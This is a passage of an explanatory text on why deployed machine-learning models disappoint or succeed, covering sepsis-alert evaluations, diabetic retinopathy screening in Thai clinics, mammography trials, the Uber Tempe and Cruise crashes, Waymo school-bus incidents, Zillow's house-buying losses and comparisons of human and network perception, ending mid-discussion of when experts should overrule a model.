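The last row of the table affects how to interpret the sensitivity. Epic advises hospitals to ignore scores from the first hour if the result of a complete blood count is not yet available, so the researchers excluded patients who became septic in that hour without a result. These patients made up 30.1% of all septic patients at Michigan. With a sensitivity of 60% among the rest, the model flagged about 42% of all patients with sepsis in time. Getting blood counts back faster might raise that figure more than improving the model would.

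### One score per patient or one per prediction

A model that updates every 15 minutes produces 480 scores in a five-day stay. Researchers usually keep only the highest score from before sepsis begins, because an alarm goes off the first time a score crosses the threshold. The result therefore depends on how long each patient is observed. If a worthless model crossed its threshold by chance in 2% of its predictions, independently each time, a patient with 10 scores would have an 18% chance of triggering an alarm, and a patient with 100 scores would have an 87% chance. Real scores change slowly, so the effect is smaller, but longer observation still gives a patient more chances to score high.

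Many septic patients received treatment within hours of arrival and so had few scores to count, while most patients without sepsis stayed for days. This difference may have contributed to version 1's AUROC of 0.47, which is worse than chance.

In other studies, the same effect makes a model look better. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, preprint, June 2026) evaluated version 2 of a sepsis model at both the patient level and the prediction level, using 31,951 hospitalisations at three hospitals around Boston. The hospitals had not retrained the model and did not show its scores to staff.

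The evaluation by patient used a septic patient's highest score in the eight hours before onset, but any other patient's highest score during the whole stay. Half of the patients without sepsis left within 4.7 hours, which gave them little time to trigger a false alarm. Septic patients stayed for a median of 6.8 days, and alarms more than eight hours before onset were not counted.

For the evaluation by prediction, they took the highest score of the past two hours, repeated this every hour, and checked whether sepsis began within the next eight:

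| | By patient | By prediction |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.86 | 0.62 |
| Positive predictive value | 14.5% | 4% |
| False alarms per correct alarm | 6 | 24 |

Other studies found a smaller gap. Wong, Currey and colleagues also evaluated individual predictions and found an AUROC between 0.75 and 0.85 with a 12-hour limit. Local retraining may explain some of the difference, and the method of averaging probably matters too. Tuttle and colleagues calculated an AUROC for each hour since admission and then averaged the results, so the fact that sepsis is most common soon after arrival did not raise the model's AUROC. If researchers pool the predictions from all hours, a model can get a higher AUROC just by giving higher scores to new arrivals.

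The right evaluation depends on how the hospital uses the score. A nurse deciding whether to respond to an alarm needs the per-prediction figure, which shows how often such alarms are right. A hospital that uses the score once per stay, to list patients for closer observation, can use the per-patient figure.

Hospitals often mute further alarms for some hours after the first, which reduces interruptions but can remove the most important alarms. When Tuttle and colleagues simulated this with an eight-hour mute, the AUROC by prediction fell to 0.53. If an alarm goes off two hours after admission and sepsis begins at hour 11, the alarm counts as false because it came nine hours early, and it also mutes the system until hour 10. The next alarm then gives the nurse at most one hour's warning.

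### Who counts as septic, and who counts at all

Sepsis has no single laboratory test, so researchers use rules to label it, and the rules disagree. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) compared scores from a locally trained version 2 of the model with three definitions of sepsis. The model ran silently on 198,494 encounters at Mass General Brigham hospitals. Sepsis-3 is common in research and was the definition used to train the model. SEP-1 is the basis for US hospitals' quality reports, and the Adult Sepsis Event is a surveillance definition from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention.

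| Definition | Septic encounters | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Sepsis-3 | 5,832 | 0.89 |
| SEP-1 | 2,366 | 0.94 |
| Adult Sepsis Event | 3,881 | 0.85 |

For the same scores and patients, the two definitions gave AUROCs that differed by 0.09, nearly as much as the difference between the best and worst of the four health systems. AUROCs from studies that use different definitions are therefore hard to compare.

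Sepsis-3, as these studies apply it, also requires that a clinician ordered a culture and antibiotics. If no one notices a patient's sepsis, the studies label him as not having it and count an alarm for him as false. When alarms are live, an alarm may also prompt a doctor to order a culture and antibiotics for a patient who would otherwise not have received them, which can make the alarm count as correct. Wong, Currey and colleagues checked for this problem and found that the rate of sepsis had not changed after version 2 went live, though all four systems had already been using version 1's alarms.

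The labels may also date sepsis too late. *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment* describes a survey in which 153 clinicians at three medical centres read descriptions of eight real cases. On average, they would have started antibiotics 7.0 hours before the patient met the Sepsis-3 criteria. If that holds for patients in general, a model that predicts Sepsis-3 three hours ahead would raise its alert four hours after clinicians would have started treatment. Eight cases are too few to give a reliable average, and people who read a case in a survey on sepsis are probably quicker to suspect it than a busy doctor.

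The choice of patients can matter as much as the label. At Mass General Brigham, 68.1% of the encounters were emergency visits that ended with the patient going home. Few of these people had sepsis, and most were easy to tell from those who did. Among patients whom the emergency department admitted to hospital, the AUROC for Sepsis-3 was only 0.75, compared with 0.89 overall. An AUROC is an average over the patients without the disease, so easy cases raise it. If a septic patient outscores 75% of the other admitted patients and 95% of those sent home, and 70% of patients without sepsis go home, the AUROC is

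0.3 × 0.75 + 0.7 × 0.95 = 0.89

The 95% is an assumption, but the result shows how a model can rank admitted patients only modestly well and still have a high overall AUROC. This may also explain part of the variation among the four health systems. At Emory and MetroHealth, which had the highest AUROCs, half of all encounters lasted about five hours or less.

Dutta and colleagues also repeated the test using only scores from before treatment and reported no significant loss of performance. This holds for scores from before orders for cultures and antibiotics under Sepsis-3, but for scores from before the first lactate order, the AUROC was 0.75 instead of 0.89. Another measure, which reflects how many alarms are correct, rose in the same analysis, so the restriction may have changed which patients the researchers were comparing.

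### Eye screening in Thai clinics

Google's system for detecting diabetic retinopathy, retinal damage that can cause blindness, had matched specialists on stored photographs before nurses in Thailand began to use it. Beede, Baylor and colleagues visited 11 clinics and interviewed the nurses for *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics* (2020). Without the system, a nurse photographed the patient's eyes and sent the images to an ophthalmologist, who could take weeks to reply. The system was supposed to give a result within minutes, while the patient was still there.

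The system did not grade images below a set quality. In the first six months, it rejected 393 of 1,838 images, or 21%. If it rejected each eye's image independently at that rate, 38% of patients would have had at least one rejected. Many clinics took the photographs in rooms they could not darken properly, and some rejected images had slight blur or dark areas but seemed readable to nurses. Patients without a usable image had to see a specialist, sometimes at a distant hospital, whether or not they had the disease.

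Slow internet connections caused further delays because each image had to be uploaded to a remote server. Some nurses also discouraged patients from joining the study, since a positive result could mean a journey the patient could not easily make.

The system detected the distribution shift in the dim images and abstained, as its designers intended. The harm came from what happened after it abstained. The designers had to choose an image-quality threshold that suited clinics with poor lighting, and someone had to decide what a nurse should do with a patient whose image was rejected. Measuring AUROC on stored images would not have revealed either problem.

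Later results were better. *Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning in a multisite national screening programme* (Ruamviboonsuk, Tiwari and colleagues, 2022) reports on 7,651 patients at nine Thai primary care sites. For retinopathy that threatened sight, the system had a sensitivity of 91.4% and a specificity of 95.4%, compared with 84.8% and 95.5% for the specialists who checked the same images. But clinics referred 31.5% of patients, including those with ungradable images or poor eyesight, so the number of referral journeys remained a concern. The study measured accuracy and did not test whether fewer patients went blind.

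### Evaluations with good results

Few clinical models are tested on outside data. *Prediction models for mortality in patients with sepsis* (Lei, Ruan and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 84 studies and found that only 18 had done such a test. Some models tested this way have held up well.

Brajer, Cozzi and colleagues (2020), in *Prospective and External Evaluation of a Machine Learning Model*, trained a model to predict at admission whether a patient would die in hospital. They used 43,180 stays at Duke University's main hospital from 2014 and 2015. The AUROC was 0.87 on held-out stays from that period. On patients from 2018, it was 0.85 at the same hospital and 0.89 and 0.84 at two community hospitals. In 2019 the team ran the model on the live record system for two months without showing clinicians the scores, and the AUROC was 0.86.

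The positive predictive value fell from 12% to 8.5% at a sensitivity of 60%. Over the same years, the share of patients who died fell from 3.0% to 1.6%. The lower death rate alone would have reduced the positive predictive value from 12% to about 7%, so the drop is not evidence that the model had become worse at ranking patients.

All three hospitals belong to one health system and use the same record software, so this was an easier test than moving the model to a hospital across the country. Because the model ran once each morning, the live scores arrived between 5 and 29 hours after admission. A team planning to discuss goals of care with a dying patient could still use them, but the scores would have been too late for many emergencies.

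*Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care and survival* (Boussina, Shashikumar and colleagues, 2024) reports patients' outcomes with COMPOSER, the San Diego sepsis model that abstains on unfamiliar records. The study covered 6,217 septic patients treated at two emergency departments before and after nurses began to receive the model's alarms in December 2022. The in-hospital death rate was 1.9 percentage points lower than expected from the previous trend, the 17% relative fall mentioned earlier. The share of patients who received the full set of recommended sepsis treatments rose by 5 percentage points.

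Because treatment improved, the alarms plausibly saved lives, but a before-and-after study cannot exclude other causes. The period before the alarms were introduced included waves of COVID-19, and the period afterwards lasted only about five months. Better detection can also lower the death rate without saving anyone. If 11 of 100 septic patients die, and alarms lead doctors to identify 20 milder cases who would have survived anyway, the rate falls from 11% to 9.2%, a 17% relative fall. Nothing suggests that this explains San Diego's whole result, but ruling it out would require a comparison with patients treated at the same time without alarms.

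The MASAI trial in Sweden made such a comparison for breast screening, randomly assigning about 106,000 women to standard screening, in which two radiologists read each mammogram, or to screening with a model that scored the images for risk. In the model group, one radiologist read the mammograms with lower scores and two read those with the highest, guided by the model's marks. Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025) reported in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the MASAI trial* that screening found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with the model and 5.0 without it. False-positive rates were similar (1.5% with the model and 1.4% without), and radiologists had 44% fewer readings to do with the model.

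Finding more cancers helps only if some of them would have caused harm. In *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading*, Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) therefore counted the cancers found between screening rounds. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women with the model and 1.76 without it. The confidence interval for the ratio runs from 0.65 to 1.18, so the trial shows that the model's group did not do much worse, but not whether it did better. The trial was not designed to measure deaths from breast cancer.

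### Why some models helped and others did not

Even a mediocre model can save time when someone has the job of responding to its alarms. In response to Kamran and colleagues' results, a spokesperson for Epic told Becker's Hospital Review that organisations with different workflows had reported benefits for patients. The best support for this comes from a randomised trial of version 1 in MetroHealth's emergency department. In *Improving timeliness of antibiotic administration*, Tarabichi, Cheng and colleagues (2022) showed the alarm to doctors and pharmacists for one group of patients and gave the other group usual care. The median time to antibiotics was 2.3 hours with the alarm and 3.0 hours without it. A pharmacist who sees the alarm can prepare the drug or call the doctor.

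Dutta and colleagues cite a second, weaker piece of evidence, a before-and-after study in which the odds of death from sepsis were 44% lower after a hospital introduced version 1's alarm. They point out that the study relied on billing codes and could have the same problem with milder cases as the San Diego study.

The models that did well also had more dependable labels. Duke's model predicted death, and in MASAI a laboratory confirmed each cancer. Unlike the sepsis labels, neither of these depends much on whether a doctor already suspected a problem.

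A hospital whose model disappoints can look for the cause with a few checks:

| Possible cause | Check |
|---|---|
| Distribution shift | Compare the AUROC with the original one among similar patients, such as those admitted from the emergency department |
| Changed disease frequency | Recalculate the positive predictive value from the old sensitivity and specificity and the new frequency |
| Poor labels | Have physicians read a sample of records and judge who had sepsis and when it began |
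| Poor workflow | Find out whether patients receive treatment sooner when staff see the alarms |

Each cause has a different remedy. Retraining on local records can correct a distribution shift, but if those records have late or missing labels, the new model will learn those errors too. A change in disease frequency may require only a new threshold and a warning to staff about how many alarms will be false. Retraining would have done little to help the Thai patients who faced a long journey to a specialist.

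Version 1 at Michigan had several of these problems. Its developer had trained it elsewhere, on billing codes, with antibiotics among the inputs. Version 2 changed the label, the type of model and the training data together, so it is unclear which change improved the results most. The model that had not been retrained for the Boston hospitals had an AUROC of 0.86 by patient, within the range of the four retrained models, which suggests that local retraining was not the only reason for the improvement. Wong, Currey and colleagues did not measure deaths or time to treatment, so it is not yet known whether version 2's higher accuracy helps patients more than version 1's alarms did.

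## Failures in driving and house buying

Clinicians usually have minutes or hours to question a model's output, but in a driverless car, other software acts on it within a fraction of a second. A crash can therefore result from a wrong prediction, the rules for acting on it, or both.

### The death in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, a test car from Uber's Advanced Technologies Group killed a 49-year-old woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the crash from the car's recordings. According to its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the software labelled each object that its radar, cameras and lidar (a laser scanner) detected as a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicyclist or "other". It then predicted the object's path from its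 earlier positions and the usual goal of objects in that class.

If the label changed, the software discarded the earlier positions. It gave "other" objects no goal and treated them as stationary. It also gave pedestrians no goal of crossing the road unless they were near a crosswalk, and the woman was not. These were its outputs as she crossed:

| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
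|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between along the next lane and stationary |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane, on a collision course |

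Calculating a velocity takes at least two positions, and after each change of label the software had only one. At every change but the last, it predicted that she would stay where she was. When a label lasted a little longer, it predicted that she would travel along the lane, as vehicles and bicycles usually do. At 3.9 seconds before impact, it had only 0.3 seconds of history that could contradict that assumption, and a person walking at 4 feet per second moves about a foot in 0.3 seconds. At the last change, 1.2 seconds before impact, the software again had no history, but it immediately assigned a goal to what it had labeled a bicycle and predicted a path in the car's lane.

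The learned perception system detected the pedestrian from 350 feet away, but it never classified her as a pedestrian, and its label for her kept changing. Engineers had decided how the rest of the software would respond to an unstable label. The system could label an object "other" when it fit no known class, but the software treated "other" objects as stationary, which was dangerous when they were moving.

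Uber's staff knew that people cross roads away from crosswalks, but nobody had built that knowledge into the software's list of goals. The company's cars had driven this route about 50,000 times, operators said they routinely met jaywalkers, and the operators' training included dummies that crossed in front of the car.

### Braking and supervision

At 1.5 seconds before impact, the software planned to steer around the woman. At 1.2 seconds, steering around her was no longer possible, and the software suppressed braking for one second. Engineers had added this delay because a false alarm could otherwise make the car brake violently. The delay gave the software time to check the hazard and the human operator time to take over, but no alert sounded when it began.

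After the delay, the software could brake hard only if doing so would prevent the collision altogether. It was too late for that, so the car sounded an alert and the software began a plan to slow down gradually. The car was travelling at 39 mph when it hit her.

Removing the delay alone would not have helped much. The software could brake at up to 7 m/s², but the deceleration could increase by only 5 m/s² each second. Based on the recorded speeds, the car was about 22 metres from the point of impact when the delay began. If it had braked at 7 m/s² from that moment, it would have hit her at about 18 mph. With the limit on how quickly braking could increase, it would have hit her at about 35 mph.

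The Volvo also had built-in emergency braking, which Uber switched off whenever Uber's software was driving. The two systems' radars could interfere with each other, and the brakes could not prioritise conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's movement. Its system avoided her in 17 and slowed the car to less than 10 mph in the other three. Volvo's own simulations assumed that the sensors worked perfectly, but a British research group also found, in a track test with a dummy and a bicycle, that the system avoided the collision or greatly reduced the speed.

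The operator was streaming a television show on her phone and looked down for five of the last six seconds. The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to react and prevent the crash. It named her distraction as the probable cause, and Uber's poor risk assessment and supervision as contributing causes. Managers had removed the second operator from the cars about five months earlier and rarely reviewed videos of the remaining operators.

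After the crash, Uber changed the software to keep an object's history when its label changed and to allow for pedestrians crossing anywhere. In Uber's simulation of the same crash, the new version labelled the woman correctly 4.5 seconds before the original time of impact and braked in time. This is weak evidence of general improvement, because the engineers knew which crash the software had to avoid.

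### The Cruise collision in San Francisco

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in a Nissan hit a woman who was crossing against the signal and threw her in front of a driverless car belonging to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors (GM). The driverless car ran over her, stopped, and then dragged her about 20 feet. Cruise and GM hired a law firm, Quinn Emanuel, to investigate how Cruise had dealt with regulators. An engineering firm, Exponent, analysed the crash. Cruise (2024) filed both reports with California's utilities regulator.

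Exponent found that the software estimated the woman's position inaccurately and wrongly concluded that something had hit the side of the car. After a side collision, the car was supposed to pull over to the outermost lane. It was already in that lane, but the software did not accept the spot because of an error in its map. Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, calculated that the car moved again about a twentieth of a second after stopping, before any remote worker could intervene. It stopped for good only after its wheel sensors detected that one wheel was turning differently from the others.

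The software labelled the woman as a pedestrian only intermittently just before impact, but unlike in Tempe, the unstable label did not cause the second movement. Exponent noted that the software responded to hitting a pedestrian in the same way as to hitting any other object that was not a vehicle. The car's side camera also recorded her legs throughout. A human driver who saw a person fall in front of the car and then felt a bump would suspect that the person was underneath. Exponent agreed that an attentive driver would have stopped to investigate.

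Earlier, when the woman first crossed the car's lane, a learned model predicted that she would be gone before the car arrived, so the car sped up from about 5.5 to 13.5 mph. She was out of the lane in time, but the planning software did not account for the possibility that the Nissan might hit her in the next lane. Koopman argues that California law still required the car to slow down for her.

Exponent concluded that a human driver would probably not have avoided hitting her, and that the car might not have either, even if it had reacted to the Nissan's collision. The second conclusion is hard to reconcile with Exponent's own figures. The Nissan hit her 2.9 seconds before the car did. Braking 0.78 seconds before impact would have prevented contact, but the car did not begin to brake until 0.25 seconds before.

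The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA, 2025) records that Cruise recalled the software on 950 cars and said that a car with the update would have stayed still. Cruise has since closed. The state had already suspended its permit, accusing it of failing to disclose that the car had dragged the woman. Quinn Emanuel blamed poor leadership, among other failings, but concluded that the evidence it had reviewed so far did not prove that staff had meant to mislead regulators. Smith (2024) pointed out that the firm's report contains nothing about GM's internal discussions, although GM was also a client.

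### School buses and dark traffic lights

US drivers learn that they must stop for a school bus with flashing red lights. In September 2025, a driverless Waymo car drove around a stopped school bus in Atlanta, and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration opened an investigation. Reuters' *NTSB says Waymo robotaxis illegally passed stopped school buses in new incidents* (2026) reports that Texas officials counted at least 19 illegal passes by Waymo cars from the start of the school year, and that Waymo recalled its software in December.

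The recall did not end the problem. NTSB's preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), describes a Waymo vehicle passing another school bus in Austin on 12 January. The bus had its red lights flashing and both stop arms out, according to Land Line's *Waymo investigated after hitting pedestrian, passing school bus* (2026). NTSB also added a 25 March incident to its investigation, according to Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving Waymo vehicle illegally passing Austin school bus*. Koopman's *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents* also concludes that the recall did not fully fix the fault.

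In the January case, a person may have made the decisive mistake. School Bus Fleet's *NTSB Determines Human Error Led to Waymo's Illegal School Bus Passing* (2026) attributes the pass to an error in remote assistance, in which staff help cars in difficulty. The headline overstates the certainty, because NTSB's findings are still preliminary. But if the account is right, referring the case to a person did not prevent the illegal pass.

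Waymo's safety chief said that its cars behave better around school buses than human drivers do, and that none of the incidents involved a collision, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Probed by US Safety Agency Over Austin School Bus Mishaps* (2026). Checking the first claim would require knowing how many stopped buses the cars encountered and how often human drivers pass them illegally, measured in the same way. About two dozen illegal passes would be 1.2% of 2,000 encounters but 0.12% of 20,000.

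During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, Waymo cars stopped at junctions where the traffic lights had gone out and blocked traffic. Waymo explained that its cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop but sometimes send remote staff a request for confirmation. So many requests arrived at once that the staff fell behind. Waymo also said that its cars had crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day without trouble. This is the company's own account, but it illustrates a weakness of abstention, which is that staff who can handle the requests on an ordinary day may be overwhelmed when many cars meet the same unfamiliar situation at once.

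### Crash rates compared with human drivers'

A driving system can fail in unusual situations and still have a low overall crash rate. In a 2025 paper, Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, most of them Waymo employees, compared 56.7 million miles of driverless travel with human crash rates on similar roads. They found 85% fewer crashes with serious injuries or deaths, and 92% fewer that injured pedestrians. In 2024, researchers from Waymo and the insurer Swiss Re found 92% fewer bodily injury claims for driverless cars over 25.3 million miles than for human drivers.

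Both comparisons involved the company whose cars were being assessed, and their results depend on how well the human benchmark matches the roads and conditions in which those cars drive. They provide very little evidence about deaths. US drivers average roughly 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles, so the expected number of deaths in 56.7 million miles of human driving is less than one.

An average can also hide a dangerous weakness. Suppose that 1% of human crashes happen in unusual situations. If a driverless car has 80% fewer crashes in ordinary situations but five times as many in unusual ones, its overall rate is

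0.99 × 0.2 + 0.01 × 5 = 0.25

of the human rate. It would still have 75% fewer crashes in total. Regulators therefore need both kinds of evidence: the overall rate to judge whether the cars reduce harm, and individual investigations to find faults that an average conceals.

### Zillow's house-buying business

Zillow, a US property website, began buying houses in 2018 to repair and resell them. Its software estimated what each house would sell for some months later, and the company based its offers on these estimates. In November 2021 it closed the house-buying business and announced that it would cut about a quarter of its staff. It also wrote down the value of its houses by $304 million because it had paid more for them than it now expected to receive. Rich Barton, the chief executive, said that "the unpredictability in forecasting home prices far exceeds what we anticipated".

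A change in the market could explain this error. House prices rose very quickly in early 2021 and more slowly later in the year. A model trained on the fast months would predict resale prices that were too high. This is a form of concept shift, because the same house had a different future price. Barton said the forecasts had been wrong in both directions, which also fits a model that lagged behind the market.

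Zillow could have lost money even if its estimates were right on average. Suppose the model estimates that two houses are worth $300,000 each. One is actually worth $280,000 because it has a damp cellar missing from the data, and the other is worth $320,000 because the owner has improved it, so the average error is zero. If Zillow offers $300,000 for each, only the owner of the damp house is likely to accept, and Zillow loses $20,000 before repairs and fees. Economists call this adverse selection. Inspections would catch some of these faults, but testing the model on held-out data covering all houses would not reveal the problem, because the houses whose owners accept are not a random sample.

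Management decisions may also have contributed. Former employees told reporters, and shareholders alleged in a lawsuit, that managers had raised offers above the software's estimates to buy more houses. Zillow bought about 9,700 houses in the third quarter of 2021 and sold about 3,000. Two weeks before closing the business, it stopped making new offers, blaming a shortage of workers to renovate the houses it already owned. Renovation delays force a company to forecast prices further ahead and pay to hold each house for longer.

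Opendoor, Zillow's larger competitor, bought more than 15,000 houses in the same quarter and stayed in business, which suggests that Zillow's problems were partly specific to Zillow. But Opendoor lost about $1.4 billion in 2022, when the housing market weakened, so price forecasting was a serious risk for both companies. Separating Zillow's own failings from the general difficulty of forecasting prices would require Zillow's original estimate, its offer and the eventual sale price for each house.

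### Which mechanisms explain each case

| Case | Mechanisms that fit the evidence | What remains unknown or does not fit |
|---|---|---|
| Tempe | Missing background knowledge about where people cross; an "other" label with no safe response | Whether people pushing bicycles were rare in the training data |
| Cruise | An unusual sequence of events; no inference that a person who disappears in front of a car may be under it | A missing modality does not fit, since a camera recorded her legs |
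| School buses | A mistake by remote staff in one incident | Why the cars passed the other buses |
| Dark traffic lights | Too many requests for human help at once | How often the cars would have been wrong without help |
| Zillow | Concept shift; adverse selection | How much of the loss came from the model and how much from managers |

None of these cases is good evidence of a shortcut. Engineers could have looked for one in the Tempe case by editing the bicycle out of the recording, as DeGrave and colleagues edited X-rays, and checking whether the software then labelled the woman as a pedestrian.

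## What people notice that models miss, and what people miss

In Tempe, the operator could have recognised the woman with the bicycle as a person, but was looking at her phone. A human check on a model works only if people can recognise the model's mistakes and are paying attention when it makes them, and researchers have tested both conditions.

### People and networks on distorted images

*Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks* (Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues, 2018) tested people and three image networks on photographs degraded in twelve ways, including blur, noise, rotation and low contrast. Both the people and the networks sorted each image into one of 16 everyday categories, such as dog, car or chair. People saw the image for a fifth of a second, followed by a noise pattern that limits further processing in the brain. The networks process each image in a single pass,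 so a longer look would have given people an extra advantage.

People and networks did about equally well on greyscale images and on images with altered colours. People did better on everything else, and by a wide margin on noise, blur and rotation. As the images became more distorted, the networks also began to favour a few categories. One network labelled almost all very noisy images as bottles, while people spread their guesses fairly evenly across the categories.

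The researchers then trained new networks on distorted images. A network trained on one distortion easily beat people on that distortion, but the training seldom helped with others. For example, uniform noise changes the brightness of every pixel by a random amount, while salt-and-pepper noise turns random pixels black or white. The two look similar to people, but a network trained on one was close to chance on the other. Even a network trained on eight distortions was only 11% to 14% accurate on the kind of noise left out of its training, compared with 6% for guessing and over 70% for a network trained on that noise. Many of these distortions were new to people too.

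Three years later, the gap in accuracy had narrowed. In *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision*, Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues (2021) tested 52 models and 90 people on 17 sets of altered images. The best models matched or beat people on most sets, but people still did better on five: sketches, silhouettes, edge drawings, blurred images, and images whose shape and texture conflict, such as the outline of a cat filled with elephant skin.

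The comparison has limits. People might have done better with more than a fifth of a second to view each image. Some of the models had also trained on hundreds of millions of images, which probably included many greyscale and low-contrast ones, so some of the distortions were familiar to them.

### Whether people and networks make the same mistakes

Two observers can be equally accurate and still fail on different images. Geirhos and colleagues (2021) measured this with error consistency, which is how often two observers are both right or both wrong, corrected for chance. If their accuracies are p₁ and p₂, chance alone would make them match at a rate of

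c = p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)

and

error consistency = (observed rate of matching − c) / (1 − c)

Two observers who are each right 80% of the time would both be right or both be wrong on 68% of images by chance. If they match in this way on 84%, their error consistency is 0.5. A value of 0 means they match no more often than chance, and 1 means they fail on exactly the same images.

| Model | Training images | Accuracy on altered images | Error consistency with people |
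|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, a standard network | About 1 million | 55.9% | 0.208 |
| ViT-L, a vision transformer | 14 million | 73.3% | 0.206 |
| CLIP, trained on images with captions | 400 million | 70.8% | 0.281 |
| Noisy Student | 300 million | 82.9% | 0.169 |

Noisy Student was the most accurate model by far, but its errors were less like people's than those of the standard network. More accurate models made more human-like errors on the five sets where people did better, but not on the other twelve.

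Networks resembled each other much more closely. ResNet-50 and VGG-16, which have different designs but learned from the same images, had an error consistency between 0.56 and 0.74 on the five sets the researchers compared them on. On every set, a ResNet-50 trained on stylised versions of those images was less consistent with the original ResNet-50 than VGG-16 was, with a consistency as low as 0.09 on one. Geirhos and colleagues suggest that networks trained on the same data learn the same shortcuts. If this also holds for medical images, a second network trained on the same hospital's X-rays would be a poor check on the first, and a person would be a better one.

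A person can be a useful check even if the model is more accurate overall. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* points out that a model with higher sensitivity than a doctor catches more sick patients, but not necessarily all the ones the doctor would catch. If a model detects 95 of 100 sick patients and a doctor detects 85, the doctor might catch all five that the model misses or none of them, and we can't tell which from the sensitivities alone.

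Newer work has not settled how large the remaining difference is. Dehghani, Djolonga and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Vision Transformers to 22 Billion Parameters*, reported that their largest model followed shape rather than texture in 87% of its decisions on images where the two conflicted, compared with 96% for people. *Directional Confusions Reveal Divergent Inductive Biases Through Rate-Distortion Geometry* (2026) uses the 2018 images to study which categories people and networks mistake for which others. It argues that their biases differ, but it uses the three networks from 2018 and variants of ResNet-50, so it provides little evidence about the latest models.

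Some reported differences come from the design of the experiment. In 2016, Ullman and colleagues cropped photographs or reduced their resolution until most people could no longer name the object. People's accuracy dropped by 71 percentage points between the last recognisable version and the next one, while computer vision models' accuracy dropped by 14. But the researchers had chosen the images at the point where people failed. *Five Points to Check when Comparing Visual Perception in Humans and Machines* (2020) repeated the search using a network's failures to choose the crops, and the difference between people and machines disappeared.

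### What radiologists and networks use in a mammogram

In *Differences between human and machine perception in medical diagnosis*, Makino, Jastrzębski and colleagues (2022) used blurring to find out which details of a mammogram matter to radiologists and to networks. Blurring removes fine detail and leaves larger shapes. If it changes the radiologists' answers but not the networks', or the reverse, the two must be relying on different features.

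Ten radiologists read the same 720 screening exams. Each radiologist saw each exam only once, at one of nine randomly chosen levels of blur, and a statistical model estimated the answers they would have given at the other levels. Five networks with the same design read every exam at every level. The researchers analysed two kinds of cancer separately: microcalcifications, which are tiny specks of calcium, and soft tissue lesions such as masses.

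Blurring made it harder for both radiologists and networks to detect cancers with microcalcifications, so that part of the test was inconclusive. For soft tissue lesions, blurring had almost no effect on the radiologists, but it made the networks less confident and worse at separating cancers from other cases. Pooling the two kinds of cancer would have made radiologists and networks look about equally sensitive to blur.

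Seven radiologists also marked the most suspicious regions in 120 of the exams. For soft tissue lesions, blurring everything outside those regions reduced the networks' performance about as much as blurring the whole image. The networks were therefore using fine detail in parts of the breast that the radiologists had not marked.

Networks trained on blurred mammograms separated soft tissue cancers from other cases about as well as networks trained on sharp ones, so fine detail was not essential. The original networks had apparently used it because it was available in training. The detail may have been a shortcut, but the experiment can't rule out that it was a real sign of cancer that radiologists overlook. The exams also included only about 30 malignant soft tissue lesions, so the result needs repeating on a larger set.

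### The broken-leg argument

A person may also know a fact that the model doesn't take into account. Paul Meehl, an American psychologist, gave the classic example in *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), a book that mostly defended formulas against expert judgement:

1. A sociologist has a formula that predicts whether people will go to the cinema on a given night. For a certain professor, it gives a probability of 90%.
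2. The professor's doctor reports that he has just broken his leg.
3. The formula has no term for broken legs, because none of the several hundred people in the sociologist's data had one.
4. The sociologist still knows what to do. A broken leg makes it hard to move about, and going to the cinema requires moving about, so he drops the formula's prediction.

In a broken-leg case, a rare fact that is obvious to a person but unknown to the model overturns the model's prediction. If a model predicts that a man will go to the cinema, a person who knows he has just broken his leg can correct the prediction from general knowledge, without having seen a similar case. A pathologist reasons the same way when ignoring a fragment of bladder on a placenta slide.

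In a 1957 article, *When Shall We Use Our Heads Instead of the Formula?*, Meehl advised experts to overrule formulas very seldom. A broken leg is an unusually good reason to do so, because almost everyone agrees on what it means and there is hardly any doubt that it happened. When an expert senses that a patient "seems different", there is more doubt about whether it is true and less agreement about what it means.

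Dawes, Faust and Meehl (1989) reviewed later evidence in *Clinical Versus Actuarial Judgment*. They concluded that clinicians who are free to overrule a formula find too many exceptions, and so change more correct predictions than wrong ones. In one study they describe, a rule for recognising progressive brain dysfunction from test results was right in 83% of new cases. Experienced clinicians were right in 58% without the rule's answer and 75% with it, so they would have done better by always accepting it.

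A hypothetical example shows why finding exceptions is so hard. Suppose a model is wrong in 10 broken-leg cases out of 1,000 and right in 80% of the other 990. An expert spots all 10 but also sees an exception in 50 ordinary cases. Overruling the model corrects the 10 true exceptions and, by luck, 10 of the ordinary cases. It also spoils 40 correct predictions, so the number of right answers falls from 792 to 772. The expert would improve on the model only with 16 or fewer false exceptions, which is less than 2% of ordinary cases.

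### When overriding a model helps

Suppose staff take over 100 cases of a kind that the model gets right 70% of the time. This helps only if the staff get more than 70 of them right. Nothing changes where they agree with the model, so the result depends on the answers they change:

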